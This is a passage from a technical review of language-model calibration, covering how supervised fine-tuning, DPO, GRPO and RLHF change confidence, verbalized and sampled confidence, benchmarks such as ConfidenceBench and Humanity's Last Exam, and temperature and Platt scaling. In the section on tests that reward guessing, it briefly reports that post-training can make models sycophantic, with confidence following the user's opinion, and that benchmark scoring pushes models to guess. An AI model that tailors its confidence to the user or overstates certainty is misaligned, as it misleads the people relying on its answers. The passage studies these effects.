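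Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses a logarithmic loss, but it can make a model overconfident even when the preference data are perfectly fair. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that the probability inside the loss is the probability that one answer is preferred to another, not the probability of the answer itself. Suppose A wins 60% of the comparisons and B wins 40%. The DPO loss is then lowest when β times the change in the log-odds of A equals ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their experiments, so the log-odds would have to rise by 8.1, which would take A's probability from a calibrated 60% to 99.98%.

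These calculations assume that the reward or the preference tracks correctness, but human preferences may add their own bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the reward models used in RLHF often favour responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are right.

### Evidence from preference training and reinforcement learning

Nakkiran and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of training methods, using three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning only, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They measured sampling-based confidence, as they had for other base models. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated, and the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained with a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, but doesn't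 rule it out for other models.

The wider set of post-trained models was mostly overconfident. The one exception was on school mathematics (GSM8K), where models that reasoned before answering were underconfident, although they were overconfident on competition mathematics. A single correction that lowers every confidence would therefore make calibration worse on school mathematics.

Xie and colleagues compared the training methods on identical questions. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained three copies, each for 1,600 steps, on seven question sets covering reading comprehension, news categories, common sense, arithmetic and trivia. One copy had supervised fine-tuning, one had DPO, and one had group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against each other. For tasks with a fixed list of labels, the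 confidence was the token probability of the chosen label. For the others, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The averages over the seven sets were:

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

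Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, even though ECE fell in both cases. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so an overconfident model's ECE can shrink just because it makes fewer mistakes. We can check this on the four tasks with fixed labels by dividing the average ECE by the average error rate. The ratio was 91% for the starting model, 96% after GRPO, 95% after DPO, and 20% after supervised training. Relative to the mistakes they still made, the GRPO and DPO models were slightly more overconfident than before.

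The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, however, so the experiment shows only that supervised training can correct overconfidence and that further training with GRPO or DPO does not. It does not show that either method would make a calibrated model poorly calibrated. The supervised training was also tested under favourable conditions. The training and test questions came from the same seven sets, and the training data included examples in which the model had to judge whether an answer was right, which is close to training for calibration directly. The DPO comparison was weak for arithmetic and trivia because the rejected response in each pair was an empty string, so the model was learning that any answer is better than none.

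Supervised training can harm accuracy if the examples don't resemble how the model itself solves problems. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on the solutions that come with GSM8K, its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 92.5% to 83.1%. They therefore trained it on solutions sampled from the model itself, keeping ones that reached the right answer, and accuracy rose to 94.6%.

They also tested the practical effect of this overconfidence in a system that answered trivia questions and looked up documents only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because almost every confidence score was close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. A user of the starting model could still separate the questions into two groups,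 but had very little control over where to divide them.

### When supervised training does the damage

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model, on instructions paired with responses, and measured the token probabilities on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the names of people and things in sentences from Wikipedia, and choosing a letter on MMLU. When they then applied RLHF to one of the tuned models, they found no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data. These findings are almost the reverse of the results described so far, which suggest that supervised training preserves calibration and reward-based training destroys it.

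The effect of supervised fine-tuning on calibration depends on the data, the number of passes through it, and whether all the weights are trained. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of responses generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration most. Conversations written by volunteers harmed it less, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to their greater variety. Calibration got worse with nearly every additional pass through the data. After one pass on the volunteers' conversations, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but later passes reversed this. Training a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights kept the deterioration very small, often about 0.001.

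Their RLHF result is weaker evidence than it looks. They trained with low-rank adapters, which their own experiments had shown to protect calibration, and they started from Alpaca, which was already poorly calibrated. The result suggests that light RLHF can leave a poorly calibrated model no worse, but it is little evidence of what heavy reinforcement learning does to a model that starts out calibrated.

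Cross-entropy training can cause overconfidence, even though in the two-answer example it should settle at 60%. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trace part of the problem to facts the model already knows. They sorted the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them, and built six training sets of equal size with different mixtures of known and unknown questions. The more known questions a set contained, the worse the trained model's calibration was on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets.

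The training curves show that when the model was trained on known questions, its test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together when it was trained on unknown questions. By the end, the model trained on known questions averaged above 85% confidence on both its right and wrong answers. Its AUROC at step 600 was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions, so in addition to being less calibrated, its confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

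One explanation is that the loss calibrates a model to the questions it is trained on. If the model already gets nearly all of them right, the best confidence for those questions is close to 100%, so training raises its confidence. That higher confidence then carries over to test questions that the model gets right less often. Removing the questions it already knows does not reliably fix this. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one science exam but got worse on OpenBookQA.

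### How much depends on the metric

In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared base and post-trained versions of models from six families on five multiple-choice tasks, and their answer depended on how they measured calibration. They first scored each option by the probability of its full text. With this method, post-training reduced the ECE in several cases, including OLMo-7B on sentence completion and Llama-3-8B on the humanities part of MMLU.

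They then replaced ECE with static calibration error, which counts the probabilities of all the options, not only the chosen one. In the same cases, the error now rose or barely changed. When they scored each option by its least likely token, the error fell again for two models on two tasks, by 1% to 6%. When they used the probability of the option's letter and static calibration error, post-training made calibration worse for every model on every task.

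Oh and Hwang consider the last combination the most trustworthy because options such as "2.2 × 10¹¹ kg" and "2.2 × 10¹⁴ kg" share most of their text, while their letter labels don't overlap. That is a good reason to prefer letters, but the case for the stricter metric depends on the decision. A doctor comparing four possible diagnoses needs all four probabilities to be right, but someone deciding whether to trust the model's chosen answer only needs calibration on that answer, which had improved in some of the post-trained models.

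The models also ranked in nearly the same order on every task, with OLMo-7B always deteriorating most and Qwen2-72B least. Oh and Hwang attribute this to differences in the post-training data and algorithms. Size is another possible explanation. In all three model families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, ECE rose at least about twice as much for the smaller model as for the larger one. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so their confidence can exceed their accuracy by less.

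Models that take images as well as text are a clearer exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning on questions about pictures. Across question sets, calibration improved more often than it got worse. This may be because the earlier versions had little training on the task they were tested on, like the T5 model that Jiang and colleagues tested straight from pretraining. If a model can't yet do a task, fine-tuning can improve its calibration by teaching it the task.

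### Why the studies disagree

Most of these findings are consistent if calibration depends on the training data and the amount of training as well as the type of loss. Cross-entropy encourages calibration only on questions like the training data, and only while the loss on unseen examples is still falling. Three passes over a narrow, machine-written set of instructions meet neither condition for an exam such as MMLU. Xie and colleagues met both, since they trained on questions of the same kind as the test. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues, and together the results suggest that supervised training repairs calibration on the tasks it covers and can damage it elsewhere.

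Reward-based training has no such safe region, because certainty earns the most reward even on the training questions. How far a model moves towards certainty depends on the penalty, the number of steps and how many weights can change. Zhu and colleagues used a restrained form of RLHF and saw little change in calibration. How they measured confidence probably contributed too. They used token probabilities on ordinary text and on the answer letters in multiple-choice exams, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often repeated answers agree, and rewarding the best answer increases that agreement.

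This explanation is a plausible reading of separate studies, but no experiment described here varied all of these factors at once. To learn how a particular recipe affects calibration, a developer would have to measure the model's calibration after each training stage.

### What one temperature can repair

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on whether post-training destroys a model's information about its own accuracy or only distorts it. They took one of their calibrated base models and trained it with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The resulting model's token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. They then adjusted the temperature, dividing the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The same constant, 2.5, largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

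A single temperature adjustment can't add knowledge about individual questions. If it corrects the model's confidence, the model must still have been giving different probabilities to easy and hard questions, but with all of them pushed too close to 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues note that earlier work on gender bias found a similar pattern, in which RLHF models behaved much like a base model at a lower temperature.

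The formula for the penalty shows why this can happen. Take a calibrated base model and three kinds of two-answer question, on which its preferred answer is right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. Train it with a reward for correctness and β = 1/3, and then apply a temperature of 2.5:

| Base model | After reinforcement learning | After temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
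| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The reward multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 1.8, 4.5 and 11 in the three cases, so the odds grow most where the model was already most confident. Lowering the temperature has roughly the same effect, so raising it nearly undoes the change. With a much weaker penalty, all three probabilities would round to 1. The model would then give the same answer each time it was asked a given question. Confidence measured by counting repeated answers would be 100% for every question, and rescaling could not recover any differences between questions. Kadavath and colleagues similarly warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

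The results of Xie and colleagues suggest that much of the information about which answers are correct survives post-training in at least one modern model. They divided the model's answers to a set of common-sense questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups the average confidence was above 99%, but accuracy ranged from 52% in the lowest of these to 98% in the highest, so even tiny differences in confidence were informative. Supervised training raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. Rescaling mostly leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so the training did more than stretch out those differences. Because that training used the same kinds of questions as the test, we can't tell whether it recovered information that reinforcement learning had hidden or taught the model something new.

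### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training also reflects the benchmarks developers want their models to do well on. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Developers who compete on these benchmarks therefore have a reason to train models that always answer. Xie and colleagues used the same kind of reward in their experiments, where GRPO gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

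In a position paper from September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extend the argument about guessing to calibration in general. They argue that post-training damages calibration because developers optimize for accuracy and don't measure calibration, and they expect the damage to continue until benchmarks include calibration. They add that RLHF can make models sycophantic, so that the models' confidence follows the user's opinion.

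Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested something close to this a few months earlier. They suspected, citing Kalai and colleagues, that models trained to produce answers would be too sure of those answers. They showed each model a question with one of its options as the answer, and asked whether it was correct. In one version the answer appeared in the model's own turn, and in the other the user supplied it. The average probability of "true" was 0.16 higher when the answer was in the model's turn (0.08 higher for GPT-5.2). Sycophancy alone would have made it higher when the user supplied the answer. The researchers inserted every option themselves, so the models had not chosen these answers, and the extra confidence came only from whose turn the answer was in. They interpret it as a kind of trust in the model's own output. The result is consistent with an incentive to guess but doesn't show that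 the incentive caused it.

The argument about guessing is a better explanation of why models seldom abstain than of why they are overconfident. A model could answer every question, attach "20% sure" to its guesses, and lose no points on an ordinary benchmark, which rewards neither accurate nor inaccurate statements of confidence. Penalizing wrong answers would not be enough to change this. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The model therefore benefits from learning whether its chance of being right is above 75%, but not from distinguishing 76% from 99%. To reward that distinction, the score has to depend on the stated confidence.

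## Is it enough to ask the model how sure it is?

Before training a model or fitting a correction, a developer can try a different measure of confidence. If a chat model's token probabilities are too high, the developer can still ask it to state its confidence as a number, or have it answer the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. If the model reasons before answering, the developer can also use the thousands of token probabilities in its reasoning.

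### Asking for a number

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried several versions on five chat models of the time, including ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. In one version the model gave a single guess and a probability. In another it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable. (Psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.) For comparison, the researchers also measured sampling-based confidence, using ten answers to each question. The ECEs for the two OpenAI models were:

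| Model and questions | Agreement of ten samples | One stated guess | Four stated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Verbalized confidence was better calibrated in every row, but not in every case the paper tested. On science questions, Claude 1's ECE was 0.216 for agreement among sampled answers and 0.265 for a single stated guess, and Llama 2 improved less consistently. The paper compares verbalized confidence with the model's "conditional probabilities", which the researchers estimated by sampling because many companies did not offer token probabilities. The result is therefore evidence that verbalized confidence can be better calibrated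 than sampling-based confidence in RLHF models, but it is not direct evidence about the probability of a single answer token.

On trivia and science, most of the improvement was in the level of the confidence, and the ranking hardly changed. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by a model's accuracy on the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. On trivia, GPT-4 scored 0.950 with agreement and 0.937 with one stated guess.

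In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) got much worse results from a similar prompt. They tested five models on eight question sets covering arithmetic, common sense, dates, law and ethics. The average ECE of the verbalized confidence was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. Most of the stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, which is roughly how people write about confidence. GPT-4's average AUROC was 0.627, so its confidence was not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

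They also tried prompts that asked the model to give several guesses, state its confidence in each step, or judge the answer in a fresh conversation. No prompt was best for every model and question set. Asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5, and judging the answer in a fresh conversation gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4.

Prompts that improved calibration did not always make the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics (GSM8K), asking GPT-3.5 to reason first cut its ECE from 0.660 to 0.101, but its AUROC dropped from 0.650 to 0.548. ECE fell because the model got far more questions right while its confidence stayed high. GPT-4 with the same kind of prompt reported 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE was only 0.064 even though its confidence could not help identify the mistakes.

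Much of the disagreement between these two papers comes from the questions they used. Tian and colleagues asked mostly for facts, which a model either remembers or doesn't, while many of Xiong and colleagues' questions required several steps of work. The standards also differed, since Tian and colleagues tested whether verbalized confidence was better than an alternative, and Xiong and colleagues tested whether it was good enough to rely on. GPT-4 could meet the first standard without meeting the second. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues went further and argued that prompting alone cannot produce good calibration.

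### Asking the question again

Repeated sampling doesn't depend on the model's description of its own uncertainty. The developer takes the answer the user received, sends the same prompt M more times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many of the new answers agree with the original:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of new answers that agree}}{M}$$

Xiong and colleagues used this version. It applies to whichever answer the user received, even if it wasn't the most common, unlike the confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured in base models.

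Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, starts from the same samples but also takes account of how the other answers are spread. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p(k) is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p(k)\,\ln p(k)$$

Suppose six of ten answers to the question about Australia's capital mean Canberra. If the other four all mean Sydney, H is 0.67. If they name four different cities, H is 1.23. The share for Canberra is 0.6 in both cases, but the entropy is higher when the other answers disagree with each other. Complete agreement gives 0, and ten different answers give 2.30.

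Entropy can rank answers, but an entropy of 0.67 is not a probability of being right. Converting it to one requires post-hoc calibration, in which someone uses questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right at each level of entropy. The share of agreeing answers is already between 0 and 1, so a user could read it as a probability without a correction.

The share is also a noisy estimate when M is small. If a model would give a particular answer 70% of the time, five samples will all give that answer 17% of the time, and the estimated confidence will then be 100%. With ten samples, this happens less than 3% of the time.

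Even so, five samples were enough to improve ranking a great deal in Xiong and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5. In the table, all the methods except the one with several guesses asked the model to reason first:

| Method | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K | Average ECE, five sets | Average AUROC, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, stated confidence | 0.101 | 0.548 | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Several guesses, stated confidence | 0.196 | 0.585 | 0.178 | 0.652 |
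| Agreement of five samples | 0.063 | 0.927 | 0.187 | 0.730 |

Agreement among samples was excellent on mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from each other because a mistake can happen at many points and lead to many totals. On average over the five question sets, agreement ranked answers best, but its ECE was no better than that of a single response with several guesses. Rewording the question each time, or adding a misleading hint to see whether the model changed its answer, gave slightly worse ranking than repeating the same prompt. More samples helped, but there was little further gain as the number approached 13.

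Combining the two kinds of confidence improved calibration further. Xiong and colleagues sampled several ranked lists of guesses from GPT-4 and found the probabilities that best explained their order. Over six question sets, this method had an average ECE of 0.069 and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.120 and 0.67 for agreement alone.

Sampling takes compute in proportion to the number of answers, so five extra samples require about six times the compute of a single answer. Sampling also fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If every sample names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the confidence is 100% and the entropy is 0, just as if every sample had named Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present semantic entropy as a way to detect arbitrary errors, not errors that a model has learned from its training data.

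On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, GPT-4's sampling-based confidence had an ECE of 0.445, compared with 0.078 on trivia (see the first table). Asking for four guesses reduced the TruthfulQA ECE to 0.198, perhaps because the prompt made the model write the true answer as well as the popular one.

### When the model reasons first

For a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer token is close to 1 almost regardless of whether the answer is right. Suppose the model adds 17 and 25 in its reasoning, wrongly gets 43, and then writes "so the total is". The next token is nearly certain to be "43", because any other number would contradict what the model has just written. The token probability measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, so it can be high even when the reasoning is wrong.

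Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured this on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. (The machine learning conference ICML lists a nearly identical abstract under the title *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*.) They compared the average probability of the answer's tokens with the average over the whole response, including the reasoning. The table shows the ECEs for two of the models on GSM8K and on a harder set of arithmetic problems, GSMHard:

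| Model and questions | Right | Answer tokens | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 |

On both sets, the ECE of the Qwen reasoning model's answer tokens equals its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model were always certain. The average over the whole response had a lower ECE in all four rows. Ma and colleagues explain this with a chart of Llama's responses to GSM8K. The average token probability starts the same for right and wrong responses, then tends to rise during the right ones and fall during the wrong ones. No single token is very informative, but the small differences between right and wrong responses add up over many tokens.

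The low ECEs on GSM8K are probably also partly luck. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level on GSMHard, their average confidence there was their accuracy plus their ECE, or about 0.81 for Llama and 0.95 for Qwen. On GSM8K, average confidence must have been within 0.053 of Llama's accuracy of 0.824 and within 0.006 of Qwen's accuracy of 0.958. So neither model's average confidence can have changed much between the two sets, although Llama's accuracy fell by 47 percentage points. A typical token in Qwen's responses had a probability of about 0.95, which happened to be close to its accuracy on the easier questions. Averaging token probabilities over the whole response is a better way to rank answers than using the final answer's tokens alone, but the average is not the probability that the answer is right.

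Other methods try to measure confidence before the model has settled on an answer, or ask a new question afterwards. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) interrupts the reasoning at 95% of its length, asks for the letter of the current answer, and records the probabilities of the options. It still rescales the result with a temperature fitted on separate questions. Ma and colleagues asked the model after its complete response whether the answer was true, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. Because the model had already processed the response, this took 88% fewer tokens than asking in a new prompt, with similar calibration. Asking in a new prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on GSMHard to 0.333, about half the ECE of confidence taken from the answer tokens, but it hardly helped a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (0.634 instead of 0.637).

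The lowest ECEs on GSMHard came from randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the probabilities of the answer tokens changed. The Qwen reasoning model's ECE fell to 0.028. But this takes about five extra passes through the network, and the researchers had to choose how much to switch off separately for each model and question set, so the method takes more work than reading a number the model already provides.

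Some recent methods use more than the average of the token probabilities. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) predicts whether an answer is correct from how token confidence changes over the whole response, without access to the text. *TRACE* (2026) computes a confidence score from the uncertainty at each step of a single response. Its extended version, TRACE+, combines several such measures using weights fitted on questions with known answers, so it is a form of post-hoc calibration. These methods also need token probabilities, which commercial models often don't provide.

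### How well current models do unaided

Because developers publish so little about calibration, the best evidence about current models comes from outside tests, nearly all of which use verbalized confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence every time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released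 at about the same time as the best ones, with 0.367.

These scores depend on accuracy as well as confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by reporting 82.7% for every answer. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by reporting 70.5% every time. The volunteer's reported confidence improved the score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by only 0.04, even though their final scores were almost the same.

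Some errors were underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, and on the unknowable questions the better models tended to report 25% but guessed right more often than that. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

#### Finding facts in documents

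In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models to answer each of 41 financial questions three times, using a folder of documents. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or higher, with an average confidence of 98.5%, and got 82.9% of them right. Claude Fable 5 put 97 answers in that range, with an average confidence of 94.5%, and got 94.8% of them right. It was overconfident on the 20 answers it placed between 80% and 89%, and got 65% of those right.

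The user in the earlier example gains 1 from acting on a right answer and loses 4 from acting on a wrong one, so acts only above 80% confidence. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence, this user would expect to gain 114 but would actually gain 18. With Claude Fable 5, the user would expect 77 and get 57. The difference between the models is large enough to affect which one to choose, but it comes from only 41 different questions. The grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as a date written in an unexpected way, so the true overconfidence is probably somewhat smaller.

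Repeated sampling would be expensive for this kind of work. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, each answer from Claude Fable 5 cost about $0.63, so ten more samples would add over $6 per question.

#### Questions that models find hard

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, and its leaderboard reports calibration alongside accuracy. The measure is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. When the exam came out, models generally got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80%. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these figures from February 2026, to which the last column adds the approximate error of a model that is always 100% confident:

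| Model | Right | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |

Calibration errors have fallen partly because accuracy has risen. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a much lower error than the first models tested, but its error was still close to what it would have been if the model had claimed complete certainty in every answer. In late November 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. The next entry had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20%, so more accurate models are still not reliably better calibrated.

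This exam is also a harsh test of calibration because its organizers accepted an exact-answer question only if several leading models had got it wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it had failed them, and newer models probably share some of the same weaknesses. A 2025 investigation also suggested that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, and the organizers have since published a revised version of the exam. The results are good evidence that models are overconfident on questions at the edge of their ability, but they are a poor guide to calibration in ordinary use.

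*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found even greater overconfidence on open research problems in mathematics. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts for these averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9 (10.3%).

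The model forecast its success before doing any work, which is harder than judging a finished answer. It also chose the problems by its own estimates, so the list over-represented problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use such forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but not whether a problem was worth trying.

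#### Knowing when to hand over

RadLE 2.0, released in July 2026 by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether models can recognize when a radiologist should take over a diagnosis. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results for 16 models on 200 cases. For each case, the model either gave a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know" for no points. Higher confidence earned more points for a right answer and lost a matching number for a wrong one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 out of 2,000, and a panel of radiologists scored 988.7.

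Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, but it did not have the highest score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing over cases it was unsure about. According to the research team, several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Open-weight and specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

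However, the score doesn't directly measure calibration. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses at every level, the best strategy is to report 4 whenever the chance of being right is above 50% and "I don't know" otherwise. As with the penalty for wrong answers described earlier, reporting confidence more precisely doesn't improve the score. The score is therefore useful for deciding whether to hand over, but it wouldn't show whether a stated 80% could be trusted.

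#### Finding out whether a prompt is enough

Verbalized confidence has improved since 2023 in some models. In *ConfidenceBench* the best two models were comparable to a person. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave verdicts more consistent with their stated confidence than earlier ones did, though this doesn't show that the verdicts were right. These improvements are enough to show that some uses of a model don't require training or a correction. For example, if an editor only needs to know which answers to check first, verbalized confidence or the agreement of several samples may be good enough.

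A user who acts only above a certain probability needs more evidence, because the same prompt gives good numbers from one model and bad ones from another, and a model that does well on trivia may do badly on research problems. The developer has to test the chosen model and prompt on questions like the ones the model will face. Checking that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, to within about 5 percentage points, takes roughly 140 graded answers at that level alone. Developers can also use some of the graded answers to fit a correction.

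## What can rescaling a confidence score fix?

The simplest post-hoc calibration changes only the number attached to each answer. A developer marks a set of the model's answers right or wrong, fits a formula that converts each raw confidence into the share of answers that were right at that level, and applies it to new answers. If answers with 90% confidence were right 70% of the time, the formula turns 90% into about 70%. The raw confidence can be a token probability, a sampling-based confidence or a verbalized one.

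The graded questions should not come from the model's training data, because the model is usually more accurate and more confident on that data. Guo and colleagues also assume that the graded questions come from the same source as the questions the model will answer later, but in practice they often don't.

### Four ways to fit the correction

Two of the four common methods work on the log-odds of the confidence, ln(p/(1 − p)), also known as the logit. The logit is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. Temperature scaling divides it by a constant T. If p is the raw confidence and q the corrected one, then

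$$\text{logit}(q) = \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 pushes it away. When a model chooses among several options, the same operation raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the formula to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated. If the forecasts are calibrated, the best T is 1. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the graded answers. This is easy to compute, but it fails if the model got every graded answer right, which can happen by luck when there are few of them. The best T is then zero, and every corrected confidence becomes 100%.

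Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, adds an intercept:

$$\text{logit}(q) = a\,\text{logit}(p) + b$$

Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Lin and colleagues see little reason to restrict a and b this way. In their tests on code repairs, temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

Histogram binning rescales confidence scores without a formula. It divides the confidence scale into bins and replaces each score with the share of graded answers in its bin that were correct.

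Isotonic regression also uses observed shares, but it chooses the bins from the data, under the rule that a higher raw confidence never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, and gets 50%, 65%, 55% and 80% of them right, respectively. Accuracy drops from 65% to 55% as confidence rises from 70% to 80%, so isotonic regression merges these two levels and assigns both their combined accuracy, 60%.

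Histogram binning and isotonic regression can fit a curve of almost any shape, but they generally need more graded answers than a formula with one or two constants, such as Platt scaling. With enough answers, the choice of method often matters little. Lin and colleagues found that replacing Platt scaling with either method changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

### Repairing the 100 answers

In the earlier example, answers with 90% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those with 60% confidence were right 50% of the time. Bringing 90% down to 70% takes a temperature of about 2.6, because the logit has to fall from 2.20 to 0.85. The same temperature brings 60% down only to 54%, since its logit was already close to zero. Platt scaling with a slope of 0.47 and an intercept of −0.19 brings 90% down to 70% and 60% down to 50%.

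| Correction | 90% becomes | 60% becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.254 | 0.60 |
| Temperature 2.6 | 70% | 54% | 0.016 | 0.227 | 0.60 |
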